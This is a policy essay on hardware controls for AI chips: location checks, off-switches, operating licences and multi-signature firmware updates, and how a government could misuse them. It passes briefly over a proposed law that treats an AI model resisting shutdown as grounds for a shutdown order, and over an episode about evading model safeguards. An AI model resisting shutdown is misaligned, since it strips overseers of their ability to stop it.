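Suppose a faction has taken control of the government and wants to use its powers to stay in office. Its opponents might include a rival party, newspapers, universities and companies that support them. As AI becomes more useful in campaigning, research and security, losing access to it would seriously handicap them.

The Center for American Progress gives a hypothetical example that relies only on the existing system for AI models and needs no chip feature. The administration could secretly decide that the Republican National Committee was a "trusted partner" with early access to the latest models and that the Democratic National Committee was not. A faction's opponents would also be vulnerable without such a feature if they rented computing, because the faction could pressure their cloud provider.

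A location record would help the faction find opponents who owned their own chips. It would show who had significant computing power and roughly where to send the police. That is a real danger, but the faction would still need people to carry out the raids.

An off-switch would reduce the number of people whose cooperation a government needed. Suppose 50 independent data centres each had a manager with a 90% chance of obeying an improper order to shut down. On average five managers would refuse, and each refusal could lead to a court case or a news story. The chance that all 50 would obey is about 0.5%. If three officials controlled the licences instead, with the same odds, the chance that all three would obey is about 73%. These odds are invented, and real people would influence one another, so the numbers are only illustrative. But an off-switch would still move the decision from many people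 to a few, which is close to what Sastry and colleagues feared.

A captured government could also cut off the electricity. This would work on any chip, but it would be obvious and need help from the power company, and most data centres have backup generators. Quietly declining to renew certain licences, by contrast, could look like a technical fault for a while.

An off-switch would add most to the government's existing powers if it worked on chips inside the United States. Those chips are also the furthest from the current proposals, because the Chip Security Act leaves them out. The danger would arise if Nvidia put licensing firmware on every chip to avoid making two versions, or if Congress later extended the rules to domestic chips.

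### Would security agencies take over a civilian system?

Critics of these features often accept that the first version would be modest, but worry about who would inherit it. The James Madison Institute, writing about oversight of AI models, predicts that a well-meant regulatory choke point "will inevitably become a tool of political power" for a later administration. "Inevitably" is too strong, since governments keep many sensitive records without using them against opponents. But the prediction could come true even if the people who design the system have good motives.

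The political scientists Henry Farrell and Abraham Newman introduced the idea of a choke point to describe a state's ability to control others' access to essential parts of an economic network. Just Security argues that the second Trump administration increasingly governs by using choke points to reward allies and punish enemies. Nvidia's chips are an obvious candidate. Export controls already restrict access to them when they are sold, and an off-switch would let the government restrict access for the rest of a chip's life.

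The government's review of AI models offers some evidence that security agencies move into civilian territory. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation, a civilian body in the Commerce Department, had been testing companies' models by agreement since 2024. The June executive order then gave a central role to the National Security Agency (NSA), the US electronic spying agency, which would use a classified process to decide which models were powerful enough to cover. De Mooy (2026), in *Five Questions the US Government Should Answer*, notes that an NSA-led group was also assigned to develop the framework for giving the government early access.

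This had a reasonable explanation, since the order followed news that Anthropic's Mythos was very good at hacking, and the NSA knows a lot about hacking. But a chip register would also be relevant to the NSA's work, because an intelligence agency would like to know how much computing power each foreign company had, and where. It would need only a copy of the records, not access to the chips. Adding a stop function would be much harder, since it would require new firmware, and anyone who inspected the firmware could see the change.

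Researchers have already suggested using the same parts for more than catching smugglers. Ansari describes a proposal for a "Global Compute Pause Button" that would combine registers of chips, operating licences and caps on how much computing a chip could do, so that governments could halt dangerous AI development. People who wanted such a pause might be glad to have the means.

### The case for making rules early

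Supporters of early rules reply that governments will act in an emergency whether or not they have a suitable law, and that an improvised response is usually worse. Their best example is the Anthropic order. Officials had no statute designed for the purpose, so they used one meant for exports. As a result, a concern about one technique for evading safeguards ended with hundreds of millions of people losing a product. Transformer called this the worst version of a licensing system because it was arbitrary and came after the model's release. Anthropic itself said the government should be able to block unsafe releases, through a process that is "transparent, fair, clear, and grounded in technical facts".

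A plan already existed when the order came, but it was voluntary. A week earlier, Olaizola Rosenblat (2026), in *Trump Drew the Right Map for AI Oversight*, had praised the executive order for creating the framework for a workable system and criticised it for not making the system mandatory. The executive order did not prevent the improvisation ten days later, which shows that having some written rules isn't enough, though it is a poor test of what a binding law would do.

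The *AI Kill Switch Act*, a bill written by Rep. Lieu and introduced in the U.S. House of Representatives on 23 July 2026, would require large AI companies to keep the ability to shut down their models. The Secretary of Homeland Security could order a shutdown after certain incidents, such as a model resisting shutdown or unintentionally causing ten deaths. The bill does not depend on any chip feature, because the company running the model would shut it down.

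The bill gives companies some protection. They could ask the Secretary to reconsider an order within 48 hours and appeal to a federal appeals court. The Secretary would have five days to answer the request, and no answer would count as a refusal. The order would stay in force in the meantime. Disobeying it could cost $20 million a day, which in 25 days would equal a year's revenue for the smallest company covered, one with $500 million in annual revenue from its models. The U.S. House of Representatives text also defines a loss of control broadly enough to include a model pursuing any goal its developer didn't intend, so an official could probably use the definition as a pretext for an order.

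The argument for early rules is less convincing when supporters apply it to chip location. Some of the bluntest recent measures, such as Nvidia's revenue threshold for foreign cloud companies, respond to Chinese customers renting chips. Location checks can't detect such rentals, so having them earlier wouldn't have removed the pressure for those measures. Location checks might help with smuggling, because better information could let BIS approve sales to firms that can account for their chips instead of treating a whole country as suspect. But the Chip Security Act doesn't require BIS to relax its rules in return.

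The Chip Security Act also has fewer protections than supporters of early rules usually want. The Center for American Progress, for example, would let the president temporarily restrict an AI model only with mandatory public disclosure, access to the courts and possibly a way for Congress to overrule the decision. The Act largely rules out ordinary court challenges. An official who wanted to improvise could still use the Commerce Department's other export powers, and would have better records of where the chips were.

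## Can the features be built so that no single government can misuse them?

Much of the danger in an off-switch or a geofence comes from letting one office decide what every chip may do. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute*, which Petrie wrote with three colleagues in April 2025, proposes either sharing that power among several states or leaving it out of the chip. The paper is mainly about treaties between rival AI powers, but most of its safeguards could also apply to export controls.

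### A second processor in a sealed case

The design seals the AI chip and its memory in a tamper-proof case with a small extra processor called the guarantee processor. Everything that enters or leaves the AI chip passes through the guarantee processor, which can keep records, sign statements about the chip's work and, if its rules require it, block that work. For example, it could halt any training run that used more than an agreed amount of computing. It could do this without showing anyone the model or the data, which matters to companies and armed forces that wouldn't let a foreign inspector see either.

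If someone breaks into the case, the unit erases its secret keys. It can also burn out microscopic fuses in the AI chip, which permanently disables the chip. The designers keep this self-destruct mechanism separate from the guarantee processor so that nobody can set it off remotely.

The rules are in the guarantee processor's firmware. The chip's owner alone, a group of states, or anyone in between could control them. *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (Petrie and Aarne, 2025) describes how a group would change them. The processor computes a hash (a digital fingerprint) of the proposed update, checks each signature against a list of approved signers, ignores duplicates and signatures from anyone not on the list, and accepts the update once it has enough valid signatures. Each version of the rules could expire, so that owners couldn't avoid a stricter version by keeping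 the old one.

David Dalrymple, who developed the original concept, had wanted a stronger safeguard, in which the chip would enforce its rules without reporting to anyone and a permanent layer of firmware would reject any later update that added surveillance or a kill switch. The 2025 paper, which Dalrymple co-wrote, concludes that this is probably infeasible in early versions. Someone would have to define "kill switch" precisely enough for a processor to recognise one in code that nobody has written yet, and get the permanent layer right the first time. Early versions would have to rely on people to reject bad updates, so it matters a great deal who can sign them.

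### Why a location limit is open to arbitrary use

The paper distinguishes rules, which treat all chips alike, from "discretionary" mechanisms, which let an authority single out a device or an owner. A cap on the size of training runs is a rule, while an operating licence is discretionary because the issuer can refuse one customer.

The paper classes a location limit as discretionary, even though a limit such as "no use in China" applies to everyone, the way a rule does. Its reason is that whoever runs the landmark servers could remove Johor from the permitted area by turning off the servers near it, without changing any written rule.

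Anonymous pings would make it harder to single out one owner. If the chip, rather than the landmark server, times the exchange, the server can answer without identifying the chip. The chip can then report to a regulator that it is in a permitted area without revealing its exact location. The server's operator can't ignore the Johor company's chips alone if it can't tell them from those in the data centre next door.

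The operator could still ignore everyone in southern Malaysia. According to a footnote in the paper, it could also refuse to answer any message that doesn't identify its sender, which would force owners to give up their anonymity to keep their chips running. The sender's network address might also identify the owner. Sending the message through another computer would hide the address, but the extra delay would make the chip look farther away. Anonymity also conflicts with some work on preventing smuggling. Tee and Happel designed their fingerprints to make it harder for a chip to fake its identity during a ping, but this would also make it harder for an honest owner to stay anonymous.

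Landmark servers run by several states would protect a whole region from a shutdown by any one of them. Suppose the chips in Johor trust servers run by the United States, Malaysia and Singapore, and need an answer from any one of the three. The United States could then switch off its own servers without stopping any chips. But any one of the three states could help smugglers by secretly moving a server to Shenzhen, or by copying its signing key to a computer there. If the chips needed answers from two of the three states, no state acting alone could stop the chips or help smugglers in this way, although any two could still stop the chips by acting together.

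### Three signatures out of five

Sharing out the servers achieves little if one company or government can sign an update that changes which servers the chips trust. Five states could instead each hold a signing key. Chips would then need signatures from three of the states before accepting a new restriction, such as one that cuts every chip in Malaysia to a tenth of its speed.

One state can't impose this alone, and neither can two. Three states must collude. Blocking it also takes three, because if only two refuse, the other three can still sign. With *n* signatories and *k* required signatures, the general rule is:

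signatories needed to impose a restriction = *k*

refusals needed to block it = *n* − *k* + 1

*International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025), a companion paper on treaties, gives the blocking number as *n* − *k*. That is one too low, since it would mean two refusals were enough here.

These numbers are reassuring only if the signatories are independent. Five offices of the US government would count as one signatory in practice, and five close allies might count as two or three. The companion paper also considers giving some states more votes than others. A state with three of the five votes could impose any restriction by itself.

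Three colluding states could also make their control permanent. Petrie and Aarne's design allows an update to change who may approve later updates, so the three could remove the other two from the list of signatories. Petrie and Aarne suggest requiring more signatures for changes to the whole system than for small adjustments. Changing the list should probably require all five signatures.

The companion paper's preferred approach requires every signatory to sign any new rule, at least when the signatories are a few major powers. If a majority were enough, it could slow down a type of chip that only one country uses much, perhaps to force that country to share its technology. The drawback of requiring every signature is that the country least worried about AI could veto every safety rule.

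### Renewals reverse the danger

Chips keep running if states can't agree on a new restriction, but they stop if states can't agree to renew an operating licence. If each renewal needs signatures from three of five states, any three can stop every chip by refusing to sign, without issuing an order. Each can claim to be waiting for more information.

Requiring more signatures protects owners from new restrictions but makes renewals more fragile:

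| Signatures required, out of five | States that must collude to impose a restriction | Refusals that stop every chip at renewal |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 5 |
| 2 | 2 | 4 |
| 3 | 3 | 3 |
| 4 | 4 | 2 |
| 5 | 5 | 1 |

One answer is to require many signatures for a restriction and few for a renewal. The companion paper suggests accepting a renewal from any one of several major states, so that chips would stop only if all of them refused. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* also mentions the opposite arrangement, in which all or most of the governments must sign each licence. That would make it harder for one government to license a dangerous project, but easier to shut down a harmless project.

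The risk of misuse depends heavily on how many states must sign a licence renewal. Suppose, for illustration, that each of five states has a 20% chance of wanting to stop the chips for a bad reason, independently of the others. If one state issues all the licences, the risk that the chips are stopped for a bad reason is 20%. If renewal needs signatures from any three of the five, the risk falls to about 6%. It is about 0.03% if any one signature is enough, and 67% if all five must sign.

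But accepting any one signature would be a poor way to enforce export controls. If China were one of the five, it could renew the licences of smuggled chips itself. Even without China, the most lenient state would decide whose chips kept running. The arrangement makes more sense for a treaty, where the rival state is supposed to have a say.

Rules that expire create the same problem as licences. In the companion paper's basic design, every state must sign a new rule, but a majority can extend the current ones. With three states, two could refuse an extension and make demands of the third. A state that had secretly freed its own chips from the system would have even more reason to refuse, because everyone else's chips would stop while its own kept working. But if a single signature could extend the old rules, a state could publicly agree to stricter rules and secretly keep its own data centres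 on the old ones.

A chip whose licence ran out could also fall back to limited use instead of stopping. It might still run in small groups, or run AI models that the signatories had already approved as safe. The papers compare this to a bill of rights. A hospital in Johor could then keep using an approved model, which would remove much of the pressure a foreign government could apply. But nobody could force owners to update the fallback rules, so a loophole might last as long as the chips.

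### Open code, outside operators and chips that only report

Shared signatures don't help if the chip contains a hidden command that needs no signatures. Publishing the firmware would let outsiders search for one, but they would still need to know that the chip was running the published code. An owner could build the code and compare its fingerprint with the one the chip reports. However, that report comes from hardware made by the company under suspicion. Petrie and Aarne therefore want outsiders to be able to inspect randomly chosen hardware as well as the code. Publishing the firmware also wouldn't stop the signatories from openly imposing a restriction.

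CSET recommends that a third party certified by BIS run both the landmark servers and the servers that collect the reports, to avoid conflicts of interest. Nvidia, for example, might be slow to report a missing chip if the customer was about to place a large order. But such an operator might still not be independent of the US government. BIS could threaten to withdraw the certification, and if the operator were an American company, the government could put pressure on it much as it can on Nvidia. An operator certified by several governments would be safer for a customer in Johor, but CSET recommends a purely American system.

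The most complete protection is to build a chip that can report its location but has no mechanism for stopping work on command. The reporting unit would hold a key and answer pings, with no connection to the chip's power, clock or data that would let it interrupt the chip's work. The firmware would contain no licence check or stop command. According to *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute*, devices that only verify would give states no coercive power they didn't already have. A location check also doesn't need the full guarantee processor, which is positioned where it could block the chip's work.

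A report-only chip still runs firmware, and a later update could add a stop command. Owners must therefore be able to refuse updates, and the paper recommends having no forced updates if the aim is to protect owners from this kind of control. However, some owners will also refuse updates that fix security flaws. A smuggler can also disconnect a report-only chip and keep using it. A government that accepts this safeguard gives up remote enforcement and relies on investigators.

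### Which technical safeguards exist

| Safeguard | Status in late 2026 |
|---|---|
| Anonymous pings | On paper; Nvidia's tool identifies each chip on purpose |
| Landmark servers run by several states | On paper |
| Updates that need several parties' signatures | On paper for AI chips; the maker signs |
| Open code | Partly real; Nvidia has published its monitoring agent |
| Independent operator | Recommended by CSET; Nvidia runs its own service |
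| Chips that only report | Partly real; Nvidia's agent only reads data |

Among existing systems, Nvidia's Fleet Intelligence has the most of these safeguards. Converge Digest reports that it supports the H200's generation of chips, but without attestation. The company in Johor could therefore inspect the agent's published code, but a regulator would have a weaker check on the company's chips. Publishing that code also doesn't reveal the chip's firmware. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* urges chipmakers to open more of their designs, and names a control processor in Nvidia's chips as an example.

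Nvidia hosts Fleet Intelligence and checks the chips with its own attestation service, according to its developer site, so the service has no independent operator. Nvidia is looking for an outside candidate to be its first chief compliance officer, according to IANS, but that person will report to Jensen Huang and the board. The hire might make Nvidia more careful, but it wouldn't give customers or BIS an outside check on the company. The June 2026 text of the Chip Security Act refers to a "trusted landmark server" but doesn't specify who should run it.

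The full sealed design is much further off. Petrie and Aarne wanted it ready for large-scale use by 2027, and proposed a research programme costing $10 million to $100 million. In late 2024, *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* estimated that researchers could design and test one version in less than two years and then add it to existing chips. Building it into new chips would take longer. Petrie and Aarne roughly estimated that such chips would replace ordinary ones in frontier AI development 3.7 to 7.9 years after a manufacturer started work, or between mid-2030 and late 2034 if one started in December 2026.

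### Safeguards in law

Laws can add protections much sooner, starting with a true ban on kill switches. It would forbid the Commerce Secretary from requiring a kill switch or geofence under any law, including as a condition of an export licence. The Chip Security Act has only a rule of construction, which guides how the Act is read. FDD Action (2026) told members of Congress that this clause "ensures" that the required mechanisms won't affect how chips work, but that overstates the clause and would fairly describe only a ban. Congress could still repeal a ban, and officials could quietly press Nvidia to add a switch voluntarily.

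Limits on data sharing would protect customers even if nobody built an off-switch. O'Gara and colleagues warn that features in AI hardware could help governments increase surveillance, and call for controls on who may see the information and act on it. The U.S. House of Representatives' June text requires the Secretary to prioritize confidentiality and cybersecurity when developing enhanced mechanisms. But it adds nothing to the existing confidentiality rules to limit which other federal agencies may use the record of chips, or for what purpose. A stricter law could reserve the record for export enforcement and require a court order for any other use. It would also help if chips reported only that they were in a permitted area, because the government would then have no more detailed location data to misuse.

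Court review matters more for an off-switch than for a location check. If a check wrongly reports that a chip has moved, the owner can appeal while the chip keeps running, but if an official wrongly refuses to renew a licence, a judgment six months later may come after the company has lost its customers. A law could require the issuer to keep renewing the licence until a judge has ruled. The Chip Security Act offers owners little help in either case because it adopts an exemption from the usual court challenges.

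An expiry date would force Congress to vote again on whether the powers were still needed. The June text has no expiry date, so its requirements continue indefinitely, although it schedules annual assessments of possible enhancements for only a few years. An expiry date would be simple for location checks, because the duty to report would end, but hazardous for operating licences. If the law lapsed and officials stopped signing renewals, every chip that needed a renewal would stop working. To prevent this, the law would have to order a permanent licence, or an update that removed the check, before it expired.

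Public logs would make secret misuse harder. Officials would have to publish each restriction, each refusal to renew a licence and each demand for customer data, perhaps with the companies' names hidden. A signature is good evidence that someone approved a restriction, so any owner who received a signed restriction could expose its absence from the log. Showing that officials have not secretly signed something is harder, and Petrie and Aarne think it would probably need evidence from every device that holds a copy of the signing key.

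The June text requires unclassified reports to Congress but allows classified annexes. The reports cover plans and assessments, not individual decisions. The Center for AI Safety Action Fund argues that the process would be transparent and that companies would control it, "only notifying the government after confirming a diversion". The June text doesn't guarantee that, because it allows the department to keep a record of chips and companies to be required to report failed checks. The company in Johor might then have to report a chip that had only lost its connection, and no public log would show how the government used the report.
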